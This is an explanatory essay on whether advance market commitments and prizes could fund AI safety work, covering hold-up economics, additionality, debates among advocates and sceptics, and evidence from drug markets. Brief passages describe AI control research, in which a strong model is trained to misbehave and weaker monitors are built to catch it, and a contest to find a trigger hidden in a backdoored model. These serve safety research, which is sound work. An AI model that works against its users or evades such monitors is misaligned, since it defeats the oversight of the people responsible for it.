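# Can advance market commitments and prizes steer AI developers toward safety work?

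## How advance market commitments and prizes work

Advance market commitments and inducement prizes pay for research by its results. A sponsor, usually a government or a foundation, describes something that does not yet exist, states what it will pay for it, and pays only if somebody delivers it. Sponsors have tried this for vaccines, carbon removal and various engineering problems. The question is whether such payments could steer frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, toward safety work they would otherwise leave undone. Candidates include interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and compute verification, technology that lets one party check how another uses its AI chips without seeing the other's secrets. Some proposals add applications of AI that would benefit many people but have few paying customers.

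### Why a developer may do too little safety work

The case for outside money starts with the fact that safety work is worth more than its producer can earn from it. Many harms from AI systems fall on people who never bought them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. The argument predates current models. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) illustrated it with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with suspect brakes, since brake faults endanger other road users as well as the owners.

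Competitors can also copy the results. If one company spends a year learning how to detect deception inside a model and publishes the method, its rivals can use it at very little cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists such spillovers and large upfront fixed costs among the reasons to expect too little safety research from frontier developers. Competition for market share also pushes developers to spend less on this research.

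However, some parts of the industry may not underinvest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier chooses its safety spending before it negotiates its fees. Because its customers keep part of the gain from that spending, the supplier may spend less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. Trout finds large distortions mainly in catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties, and far less evidence of them in frequent, minor accidents. If both are right, customers already pay for a fair amount of safety, and outside money can add most where losses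 would be rare and very large, or would fall on third parties.

The argument that competition leads AI developers to underinvest in safety is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic principles and evidence from other fields. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, but the studies of AI competition it discusses are theoretical models.

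### Push funding, pull funding and prizes

A sponsor can encourage research through push or pull funding. Push funding is money paid before the work, such as grants, salaries and research contracts. Pull funding is money promised in advance and paid only if someone delivers a stated result. Glennerster, Kremer and Williams (2006) make nearly the same distinction in *Creating Markets for Vaccines*, between programmes that subsidise research inputs and programmes that reward developers for creating the desired product.

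The choice between push and pull funding matters because researchers usually know more about their own prospects than a grant-maker choosing among their proposals. Under pull funding, a team that privately doubts its idea has a reason to drop it, since the team will bear the loss. Glennerster and colleagues add that pull funding gives researchers less reason to pursue side goals such as journal articles. But the developer must finance years of work with no assurance of income, which makes pull funding a poor fit for basic research. Glennerster and colleagues therefore favor push funding for basic research and pull funding for turning research into a usable product. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) likewise presents pull funding as a supplement to direct research support.

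The most familiar pull incentive is the patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly worth as much as customers can pay. Where customers are poor, or the people who benefit are not customers, a patent is worth little and a sponsor has to supply the reward.

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. It is simple to run because the sponsor pays once and needs no long contract. But because that single payment usually goes to one winner, the prize gives nobody a reason to improve on the winning entry, and without a longer contract the winner has no obligation to supply the product to the public. If a contest rewards the best entry by a fixed date, the sponsor may also have to pay without getting what it wanted.

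An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or subsidise its purchase if it meets set criteria. The developer earns the reward through sales, so the reward depends partly on whether buyers choose the product.

| | Grant (push) | Inducement prize (pull) | AMC (pull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sponsor pays | Before or during the work | Once, to the first or best entry | With each purchase, up to a limit |
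| Who bears the cost of failed research | The sponsor | The contestants | The developers |
| Who decides whether the result is good enough | The sponsor, in advance, from a proposal | Judges, against written rules | A committee, against written rules, and then the buyers |
| What the recipient owes afterwards | Usually an account of the work | Usually nothing | Continued supply at a capped price |

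### An advance market commitment step by step

The fullest early design is in *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005), by a group of economists, lawyers and health specialists convened by the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. The report works through the example of a malaria vaccine. Its numbers are illustrative, not recommendations, but they show how the parts fit together.

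Sponsors first write the target specification, the criteria that decide whether a result earns payment. For a vaccine, these include minimum efficacy, duration of protection, dosage, storage and regulatory approval. The group advised sponsors to specify what a vaccine must achieve but not how. For example, the contract should set a minimum period of protection against severe malaria, but it should not require the vaccine to attack the parasite in the blood. An independent committee then judges the candidates. It may relax a criterion to admit a useful vaccine that narrowly misses it, but it may not tighten one, because a sponsor who could make the criteria stricter late in the process could avoid paying.

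In the malaria example, the producer is guaranteed $15 per treatment for the first 200 million treatments. The country that uses the vaccine pays $1 of this, and the sponsors pay the other $14. The amount an AMC's sponsors add to what ordinary buyers pay is called the top-up. The sponsors therefore owe at most $2.8 billion. The whole market is worth $3 billion, which the group chose to match the lifetime revenue of an average new medicine in rich countries.

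In exchange, the producer accepts a price cap. Once it has sold the 200 million treatments, it must keep supplying eligible countries at about the cost of production, which is $1 in the example. Under an ordinary patent, the inventor earns a return by charging users more, whereas with the two-stage price the sponsors provide that return and users pay a low price from the first day.

Two contracts make the promise enforceable. Any firm may sign the first, the Framework Agreement, while its research is still under way. It binds the sponsors to their terms and requires almost nothing of the firm. A firm that produces a qualifying vaccine may then sign a Guarantee Agreement, under which it receives the top-up and must supply the vaccine. If it fails to do so, it faces financial penalties or must license the technology to others. For a product already near the market, the sponsors can skip the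 stage open to any firm and contract with named suppliers.

The sponsors guarantee a price but not a quantity. They pay only when countries buy the vaccine, so they owe nothing for one that meets every written criterion but that no country wants. A later product may compete for what remains of the 200 million treatments only if it is better than the first, not a copy of it, and this rule is directly relevant to research that rivals can imitate. The group also suggested that the sponsors could give notice after 20 years without a vaccine and let the commitment expire ten years later, or end it sooner if the disease itself receded and a large majority of the committee agreed.

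In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, Kremer (2001) argued that developers neglected vaccines for malaria, tuberculosis and African strains of HIV because they feared they could not sell enough at a sufficient price. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed a remedy in full, an advance commitment to buy such vaccines, in their book *Strong Medicine* (2004). No sponsor had acted on the idea by then, which they attributed to the lack of a ready-made political constituency, in a passage quoted in a review for the Carnegie Council. In November 2004 Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, announced that Britain was willing to join other donors in a commitment for a malaria vaccine. The G7 finance ministers endorsed the concept in June 2005, according to the Center for Global Development's *Advance Market Commitment* page, two months after the center's working group published its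 report. The first AMC to operate was a pilot for pneumococcal vaccines. Donors pledged funds for it in 2007, and it opened in 2009.

### Hold-up

Vaccine developers needed such a promise for two reasons, poverty and hold-up. Hold-up is a buyer's power to force the price down once the seller has made an investment it can't recover, and the prospect of it discourages sellers from investing. One pharmaceutical executive told the Center for Global Development's group that "our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS", because the company would have to give it away.

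In a hypothetical example, a product would be worth 100 to its only buyer and cost 60 to develop, with no production cost after that. Developing it would create a net gain of 40. But the two sides negotiate the price after the seller has spent the 60, when the seller will earn nothing without a deal. If they bargain as equals, they split the 100 evenly, and the seller receives 50 and loses 10 overall. The seller foresees this and never develops the product. The buyer also loses, because it would gladly have paid 61 at the outset but cannot credibly promise not to haggle later.

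Now a sponsor commits, before any work begins, to pay the seller 15 on delivery. The seller expects 50 from the buyer and 15 from the sponsor, which covers its cost of 60, so it goes ahead.

A fund of 15 is enough only if the seller doesn't have to bargain for it. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents a formal model in which the sponsor buys on the users' behalf and the seller can collect the fund only by reaching a deal. The fund is then part of what they bargain over, so the seller keeps only its share. Half of 15 is 7.5, which brings the seller's income to 57.5, still short of the 60 that research costs. The fund has to reach 20, so that the seller gets half of 120. More generally, let *V* be the product's value, *R* the cost of research, *β* the share of the gains that the seller can win, and *F* the fund. The seller invests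 if *β*(*V* + *F*) is at least *R*, so *F* must be at least *R*/*β* − *V*, which is larger when the seller's share is smaller.

The sponsor must also be unable to take the money back. If it could recover unspent funds, it would treat each payment as a new cost in the negotiation, and its earlier promise would have no effect. This is the reason for the emphasis on escrow accounts and enforceable contracts, and for the worry about whether sponsors will keep their word over a decade or more.

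Tsoy's supplier is in a similar position to the seller in this example, because it pays for safety first and negotiates fees later. Hold-up requires a buyer who wants the product and can pay for it. Much other safety work has the more basic problem that its beneficiaries are bystanders, so there may be no such buyer. A sponsor then has to provide the demand as well as protect the price.

### Why the form of the subsidy matters

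A large fund does not guarantee more of the product. Suppose a single company makes a vaccine that already exists, so the only investment left is a factory. A sponsor sets up a $1 billion fund that pays the company a top-up of $10 per dose until the money runs out. A plant that makes 10 million doses a year would empty the fund in about ten years, and a plant twice as large would empty it in about five. The company collects the same $1 billion either way, so the top-up gives it no reason to build the larger plant.

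Kremer and colleagues prove more generally that if the fund earns interest at the market rate until it is paid out, a monopolist installs the same capacity as it would with no AMC. Its profit is π(*Q*) + *βF*, where *Q* is capacity and π(*Q*) is what the company would earn without the commitment. Because *βF* does not depend on *Q*, the commitment raises the company's profit without changing what it does. The same result holds in the model for several competing suppliers, provided that they would use all the capacity they build.

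This result depends on interest. In 2005 the Center for Global Development's group expected a plain top-up to speed up factory building, because early revenue is worth more than late revenue. That reasoning holds if the seller loses money by waiting, for instance because the fund's real value shrinks over time, but not if interest compensates for the delay.

The more reliable correction is to tie the amount a company can claim to its capacity. Under a supply commitment, the sponsor sets a target output, and a company that supplies half the target can draw at most half the fund. With a target of 20 million doses a year, the small plant in the example now earns $500 million from the fund and the large one earns the full $1 billion. Profit becomes π(*Q*) + *βFQ*/*q̂*, where *q̂* is the target, and each extra unit of capacity up to the target increases the second term. The economists who advised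 the pneumococcal pilot, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, recommended this form. A stricter version, the forcing contract, pays the subsidy only if the company produces the full specified amount. In the model, this leads even a monopolist to build as much capacity as a sponsor who owned the factory would. The same problem would arise in AI if a sponsor wanted developers to use a safety tool widely but wrote a contract that paid the same total however few of them adopted it.

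### Close and distant targets

The factory example concerns a technologically close target, a product already in late development. A technologically distant target still needs basic research, so the aim is to influence whether a company starts at all. That decision depends more on the amount of money than on the payment schedule. The plain per-dose subsidy, which does not increase a monopolist's capacity, can still get a research project started if the fund is large enough to cover the shortfall in the hold-up calculation.

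The two kinds of target also differ in what the sponsor does not know. With a close target, published trials have shown what the product is like and that it works, but the sponsor does not know how much it will cost to produce. The firm does know, and has reason to exaggerate. The pilot's advisers interviewed industry participants and consultants at some expense and still could not narrow the plausible range of costs by much. The sponsor must either offer a price that may prove generous, and risk being accused of a giveaway when the true cost comes out, or offer less and risk that the firm supplies too little or declines.

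When the target is distant, the sponsor does not know whether any approach will succeed, and the researchers can judge their chances better. The sponsor also cannot foresee every way a product might meet the wording of the contract and still be useless. In the hold-up example with a fund of 20, suppose the company could skip the research and make, at no cost, a worthless product that fits the wording. The sponsor and the company would both gain from passing it, because a deal releases the 20, and the company would receive 10. Honest research would earn the company nothing, because its half of the 120 would only cover the 60 it spent. A buyer who must put in even a small sum of its own, such as the country's $1, would refuse the worthless product, so the company could not earn the 10 this way.

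Kremer and colleagues call this copayment a "kill switch". They give it to the country because a sponsor holding it would end up making a deal over money it had already committed. The arrangement depends on a customer with something of its own to lose. A new safety device for AI chips might have such a customer, but a finding about how a model represents its goals probably would not. The sponsor would then have to rely entirely on the written criteria for screening.

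When a target is years from production, the firm knows no more about its future costs than the sponsor does, so the sponsor need not pay the firm extra to reveal what it knows. In some cases this saving exceeds the cost of the research the sponsor must cover. In their review of the pilot, Kremer and colleagues suggest that distant targets may offer larger benefits overall, but they expect politics to favour close ones. Firms with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and a politician may have left office before a distant target produces results.

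### Additionality

A sponsor that prefers close targets may well pay for a product that would have arrived without help. Additionality is the research or output that would not have happened without the payment. Pull funding protects a sponsor from paying for failure, but not from paying for a success that was coming anyway. In the extreme case of the monopolist with the unchanged factory, the vaccine works and the contract is honoured in full, but additionality is zero. There may also be little or no additionality if AMC money simply replaces other funds that the donor then moves elsewhere.

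Additionality is hard to measure even after a programme has run for years. Even Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment that paid for the pneumococcal vaccine, accept that the vaccine being good value does not prove that the commitment was, because nobody knows whether or when the vaccines would have appeared otherwise.

The problem is at least as serious for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have already adopted common safety measures voluntarily, so a sponsor could easily pay for work that was already planned. The risk is greatest where safety research has capability spillover, meaning that work paid for as safety work also increases a model's general ability. Developers already have a commercial reason to do such research because it improves their products. A prize for it would probably attract many entries and change little.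 The number of winners and the amount paid out are therefore weak evidence that any of these schemes works, whether in medicine, climate or AI. The test for each is how much more research or output exists than the best available estimate of what would have existed without the payment.

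## Three views on paying for AI safety results

People who have written about pull funding for AI safety take roughly three positions, and several hold parts of more than one. Advocates want rewards of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Selective users would pay only for results that somebody can check. Sceptics doubt that rewards would produce the work that matters most. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers and donors discuss their work.

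The sums under discussion have grown with the value of AI companies. *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), the announcement of an essay contest run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at $180 billion and said that Anthropic's cofounders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. One contest question asked entrants what they would do if they ran the foundation.

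### Advocates of very large rewards

One entrant proposed committing billions of dollars to rewards for specific safety results, arguing that a donor may be able to describe a result without knowing which researchers could achieve it. For example, a donor might want a cheap way to make it harder to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The donor could define the result as a stated reduction in the risk of theft, as estimated by independent forecasters with good records. A grant-maker would have to guess which researchers could achieve this, whereas a prize sponsor can let anyone try and pay whoever succeeds.

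Most researchers couldn't afford to enter such a race with their own money, so the entrant expects investors to cover their costs in exchange for a share of the winnings. Suppose a $500 million reward attracts ten teams, and each needs $5 million and has a 5 per cent chance of winning. Each team's average winnings would be $25 million, five times its costs, but it would have a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing. An investor who backs all ten for half of any winnings pays $50 million and can expect $125 million back on average, although half the time nobody wins and the investor loses everything. Investors would also study the teams' chances closely because their own money is at stake, which would spare the donor that work.

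The entrant hopes that this money would attract company founders as well as researchers. The essay borrows an idea from Nan Ransohoff's *There should be 'general managers' for more of the world's important problems*. Ransohoff, who helped start a purchase commitment for carbon removal, wants more people to take charge of a whole problem and stay with it until they solve it. Ransohoff's examples include Evan Wolfson, who worked for about thirty years to make same-sex marriage legal in the United States. Such people need generous funding and the freedom to choose their own approach. The entrant argues that investors provide both when they expect a profit, and that this has already drawn talented people into the race to make AI more capable.

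Founders who come for the money may leave once the sponsor has paid them. The entrant accepts this and suggests a series of prizes, each building on the one before. Such founders will also work on whatever the contract rewards, so the choice of targets is very important, and the proposal sets aside a few million dollars for it. Small contests would first collect ideas for outcomes worth buying. Safety researchers would then put a price on each, perhaps by dividing play money among the outcomes, and lawyers and economists would work out which contracts were practical. One illustrative price is $1.2 billion for a tool that automatically traces the circuits, or chains of internal steps, by which a model reaches its answers.

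The entrant compares this stage with the Center for Global Development's work on vaccines. That work cost one to two million dollars, according to an estimate the entrant got from the AI model Claude. This is about 0.1 per cent of the $1.5 billion donors later committed to the pneumococcal pilot.

Other advocates stress the shortage of grant-makers. Grant-makers have to read each application and judge the applicants, so giving out ten times as much money takes far more staff. A prize can grow tenfold without a matching increase in the number of judges, and it's open to people no grant-maker has heard of. Some of these advocates would copy the vaccine design and have donors top up the payment when AI companies buy safety tools that meet a written standard. An AI company could then refuse a useless tool, much as a country can refuse a useless vaccine.

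Governments could make similar promises. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group in Washington, argues that interpretability is falling behind AI's general abilities. It cites a projection that companies may need five to ten years to understand their models' internal workings reliably, while some forecasts put human-level AI as early as 2027. It adds that industry is unlikely to do risky research that brings no immediate commercial return. It therefore asks Congress to fund interpretability through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation.

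In its memo, FAS lists AMCs among the suitable tools, along with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises by federal agencies to be the first buyers of interpretability products. It doesn't say how large a commitment should be or what a product would have to do to earn it. FAS also concedes that standard measures of interpretability may be premature, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing them. Its case is more cautious than the contest entrant's, since pull funding is only one of several things the government would try.

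### Selective users

Oscar Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, recommends prizes only under three conditions. The winner should be hard to predict, because otherwise a sponsor could fund the obvious team in advance. A correct solution should be easy to recognise. Mathematical proofs are usually much easier to check than to find, but a policy idea may be harder to judge than to think of. Publicity should also help, since the reputation from winning a well-known prize can attract more effort than the money alone. A public prize is a poor choice in sensitive areas, where publicity could do harm.

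The table shows how Delaney applies these conditions to different kinds of safety work.

| Area | Result a sponsor might pay for | Suitability for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Compute verification | A set number of devices that limit a data centre to running models, or a working prototype | Probably the best |
| AI control | A monitor that catches a stated share of a stronger model's harmful actions | Plausible |
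| Interpretability | The hidden trigger in a model that the organisers have altered | Good for some problems, but research may change direction |
| Alignment | A panel's verdict that researchers have solved the problem, or a regular award for the best paper | Poor for technical criteria, possible with expert judges |
| AI policy | None suggested | Probably poor |

Compute verification is the best candidate because engineers can already describe the desired devices in detail. One such device would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for fitting these devices to data centres. A sponsor could promise to buy a certain number of them (an AMC) or offer a prize for the first prototype to meet limits on cost and quality. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has also proposed pull funding in this area.

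Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution, or even part of one, precisely enough to base a technical prize on it. A sponsor could instead promise billions of dollars if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that alignment had been solved. But Delaney expects progress to come in many steps and so doesn't favour one big prize at the end. Annual awards for the best papers would recognise smaller steps, although judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

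AI control falls between these two. Researchers in this field assume that a model may be working against its users and look for ways to stop it from doing damage. A sponsor could train a strong model to misbehave and ask contestants to build a monitor for it from a weaker model. The monitor would have to catch a minimum share of the harmful actions within a limit on computing power. Judges could measure both, but someone would still have to decide how closely the test resembles a real deployment.

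For interpretability, Delaney's example is a $50,000 contest in which Patel and the trading firm Jane Street asked people to find a trigger they had hidden in a model. The organisers knew the answer, so they could check entries easily. But research methods in interpretability change quickly. Delaney mentions sparse autoencoders, which separate the concepts inside a model. They were once popular, but researchers now rely on them less. A sponsor who had promised in advance to pay for progress with them might have paid for something nobody wanted.

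Some people think a sponsor can do without precise criteria. A reader of *AI safety prizes* on Delaney's site proposed a $1 billion "Rolling Hindsight prize" for making things go well in general. In each of the ten years after a given year, a new jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well. The scheme would cover ten years of work, for a hundred awards in all. Later juries would know more about what had turned out to matter, and contestants would have to guess what ten different juries would value. Delaney worries that when expert panels do the judging, contestants learn what the judges like and try to look good instead of being good.

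Delaney also argues that prizes make financial sense for donors whose wealth is in AI companies. If their investments are growing quickly, a promise to pay in a few years costs them much less than a grant today. Delaney thinks this could more than double the value of what they give. Another reader replied that contestants discount future money too. For example, a donor whose $1 million will double in a year can make a $1 million grant now or promise a $2 million prize for next year. If contestants could also double their money in a year, they would value the two equally and the donor would gain nothing by waiting. If contestants could earn only 10 per cent, the prize would be worth about $1.8 million to them today, and most of the advantage would remain. But a researcher who needs money for rent and computing may value the prize at less than $1 million today, and would then do better with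 the grant. For researchers who lack money or dislike risk, Delaney recommends combining push and pull funding.

Employees of AI companies might also find prizes a convenient way to give. Some researchers worry that taking money directly from these donors would hurt their reputations. Delaney expects published criteria and independent judges to reduce this problem but not remove it. A donor who pays later may also be able to use more advanced AI to help with the judging, which would free experts from reading grant applications now.

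### Sceptics

Most sceptics begin with the problem of how to specify the target. A commenter on the contest entry said that many alignment problems have no reliable measure for grading solutions. Where one exists, the commenter added, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem by trial and error, so sponsors could define prizes only for problems that no longer needed them. The entrant replied that some results are easy to describe even though nobody knows how to reach them. The most likely example is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. For less exact goals, the entrant would use trusted judges, but accepted that they would need time to earn that trust.

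In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* what result in alignment would justify a $1 billion prize. He thought donors would be excited to fund a well-designed one, but he wanted somebody to do the hard work of deciding what deserved the reward before anyone launched it. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion from the same year, *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment*, proposed prizes of $1 million to $10 million for clearly defined intermediate problems and warned that "solve AI alignment" was too vague. One reply suggested that the first $1 million should go to whoever could define the alignment problem.

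In a short 2022 study, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The author, who spent about sixteen hours on the study, mildly favoured the idea if somebody could run the contest especially well. The biggest obstacle was that alignment researchers did not agree on which questions mattered most. The author also cited a warning from Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, that contestants need to know what a winning entry looks like. If the only rule is that five experts must like the proposal, outsiders have little reason to spend months on it. The author feared that a badly chosen question could lead many people to do useless work or to make AI systems more capable.

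A separate objection concerns additionality. Even a clear target may attract only people who were already working toward it. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the study's author, argued that a contest would need many entrants from outside alignment research, or it would mostly move existing researchers from one problem to another. Critics of an earlier contest made a similar complaint in the comments on *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019). One former follower had lost interest because the money seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway.

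A defender of that contest replied that the critics were judging it too early. Paying leading researchers for work they would have done anyway is wasteful at first, the defender argued, but it shows other people that good work earns money. A newcomer might need months to develop an idea, and won't start unless the prize seems likely to still exist when they finish. The defender therefore wanted sponsors to promise, when they announce a prize, to keep awarding it for a substantial time. Another participant thought prizes might begin to work once a productive researcher could expect to make a living from them.

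Contests may also discourage researchers from sharing what they learn. A team that publishes a useful tool or a failed experiment helps its rivals, so it has a reason to keep such work to itself, and other teams then waste time repeating it. Delaney also raises this problem and suggests smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures if the team publishes them. This might work, but the sponsor would have to judge many more entries and write criteria for each stage.

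The last objections concern money and whom it attracts. Peter Wildeford argues in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022) that many prizes are too small once contestants allow for the chance of losing. If a project costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $1 million for the expected winnings to cover the cost. People who can't afford to lose $100,000 will need a larger prize or some money in advance. He suggests that sponsors estimate these figures from the contestant's side, raise the prize if necessary, and offer starting capital to promising teams. A commenter named Kirsten replied that the risk of publishing something poor under her name put her off more than the prize attracted her.

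Larger sums might not attract the researchers a sponsor most wants. Buhl suspected that the researchers most attracted by money would not be the best ones, because people with established careers in computer science already earn well and would lose a good deal by changing direction. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 post, suggested paying a thousand respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with a further $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. It predicted that even $1 million would not attract about twenty people in industry who already earned enormous salaries, though everyone else would accept.

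A company has even more to weigh against a prize than an employee does. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the funding round that Patel's announcement mentions, so a $1 billion prize would equal about 0.12% of the company's value. Sceptics can argue that a frontier developer will put its best people on its next model, whatever a philanthropist offers for safety work. Delaney, too, thinks prize money would motivate independent and academic researchers more, and suggests limiting some awards to work done outside the frontier companies.

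Several people think prestige matters more than the size of the prize. Austin, who replied to Delaney on the Effective Altruism Forum, was enthusiastic about AMCs but thought that people who like prizes overestimate the importance of a large sum. He thought organisers should spend more effort on finding contestants and giving them quick feedback, and he liked the idea of a "Nobel prize for AI safety" whose main reward would be recognition. Chris Leong answered that money can help a new award acquire prestige. Vladimir Slepnev, who helped organise the earlier alignment prize, had also put prestige first in the 2019 discussion. He believed that people rarely work for a chance of money unless the sum is absurdly large.

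A Rethink Priorities study tried to estimate how much research time a very large prize would buy. The author started from the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each for famous mathematical problems, and guessed that people had spent about 7 million hours on them. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one-fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. If a sponsor paid out $1 billion, each hour would have cost about $5,700. The author doubted that cutting the prize to $100 million would greatly reduce the number of entries, and at that size the cost would fall to about $570 an hour. These figures are very rough, but if they are close to right, most of a $1 billion prize would buy no additional research time, and a sponsor could justify it only by the value of the solution.

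Organisers can also overlook how much of other people's time a contest takes. In a reply to Wildeford, Erich Grunewald estimated the labour behind the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for new areas to fund. He assumed 143 entries, each taking about 27 hours to write and a little over an hour to judge, which comes to roughly two years of full-time work. Another commenter thought something so important justified two years of work. Grunewald's point was that the organiser doesn't see most of this work, and he did not say the contest was a mistake. In a large safety prize, contestants would spend some time that could have gone to other safety research.

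Funders could also pay for researchers' time directly. Rethink Priorities suggested that very large salaries for alignment researchers might do better than a prize, because a salary secures nearly full-time work and nobody has to run a contest. A participant in the 2019 discussion similarly proposed a steady subsidy for beginners and their mentors.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four points.

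1. Whether pull funding redirects research. Advocates expect it to bring founders and investors into the field, while sceptics expect it to reward people who are already there. Medicine, climate and engineering offer some evidence, because sponsors in those fields have made large promises and researchers can look for changes in what companies did.

2. Whether sponsors can specify the targets. Delaney's answer differs from one area to the next, so a good specification for a chip device would tell us little about alignment. The contest entrant thinks a few million dollars of preparation would produce enough good targets to justify billions in rewards. Sceptics think the missing piece is scientific understanding, which lawyers and economists cannot supply.

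3. Whether the sums would be enough. A prize that changes an academic's plans may have no effect on a frontier developer. The answer therefore depends on who has to do the work, and on whether outsiders can do it without access to the developer's models and computers.

4. Whether other tools do better. FAS would use AMCs alongside grants, tax credits and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing, and Rethink Priorities thought salaries might be a better use of the money. A prize can produce a useful result and still be a poor choice if the same money would have produced more as salaries or grants.

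## Whether larger markets redirect drug research

Pull funding works only if companies move their research toward expected revenue. The drug industry is a good place to check this because economists can count trials and approvals. Little direct evidence exists on AMCs. Navarro's literature review, *Advanced Market Commitments* (2019), lists their effect on early- and late-stage research as a gap. Economists have instead studied events that made some drug markets grow faster than others.

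Testing whether larger markets attract drug research requires cases in which a market grew for reasons unrelated to new drugs. Comparing large markets with small ones isn't enough, because a good new drug creates sales of its own. Research and revenue would therefore rise together even if revenue attracted no research.

### Ageing and new drugs

The ageing of the American baby boomers is one such case. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a survey to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held these spending patterns fixed and calculated how much each market would have grown between 1970 and 2000 from changes in population and income alone. When a category's potential market grew by 1 per cent relative to the others, about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs entered it. The response was about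 as large for drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States.

Acemoglu and Linn point out that actual use rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, so the number of new drugs may simply have risen in proportion to sales. That would explain why new drugs increased four times as fast as the potential market, which otherwise looks implausible. The result's heavy dependence on antibiotics is a more serious weakness. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

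The estimate is also better evidence of which diseases companies research than of how much research they do. Acemoglu and Linn compare categories within the same period, so a company could produce their result just by moving its researchers from children's diseases to those of middle age. When they drop the controls for changes that affect the whole industry, a 1 per cent larger market brings only about 0.2 per cent more non-generic drugs. They warn that other trends also influence this lower figure, but a sponsor who wants more research in total still should not rely on the higher one.

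Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, also found a small response. They measured market size as expected spending on each class of disease over a drug's patent life, and estimated that a 1 per cent larger market brings about 0.25 per cent more new drugs. The estimate in their 2015 published version was 0.23 per cent, which implied that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of additional revenue. This is an average across diseases, so the revenue needed for a particular neglected disease could be very different. It also counts a breakthrough and a minor improvement as one drug each.

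Acemoglu and Linn roughly estimate a cost of $1.5 billion per additional drug, but they treat the potential market as actual sales. If actual sales grow four times as fast as the potential market, as their other estimate suggests, the cost is closer to $6 billion. The evidence therefore supports a cost in the billions of dollars, but not a precise figure.

### Policies that enlarged particular markets

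Government policies are a better test because they start on a known date. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a fund that shielded makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, began to pay for flu vaccines. All three policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and Finkelstein found no sign that new technology had prompted the policies.

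Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each of the six diseases. Afterwards they started about 1.2 more a year than expected from trends in up to 26 unaffected diseases. Seven or more years after a policy began, regulators were approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each disease. For every extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research. Finkelstein suggests that the response was small partly because few products were ready for trials. Also, only about 40 per cent of vaccines that enter trials win approval, and those that do still have to share the market.

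Companies responded to expected revenue, which did not always materialize. Finkelstein estimates that Medicare's decision raised flu vaccination among older people by at most 15 percentage points, and probably by close to nothing, although the industry had expected much more. The research may still have been worthwhile. In 2003 regulators approved the first new flu vaccine in 25 years, a nasal spray that was much more effective in healthy adults than the older vaccines. Finkelstein estimates its benefit at more than $4 billion a year, attributing the vaccine to the policy and assuming that older people would use it too.

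For hepatitis B, by contrast, an excellent vaccine already existed. Finkelstein concludes that the additional research only helped companies take customers from one another. The waste was small, about $20 million a year, compared with more than $7 billion a year in benefits from wider vaccination. A sponsor who pays only for research would have no such benefit to offset the waste.

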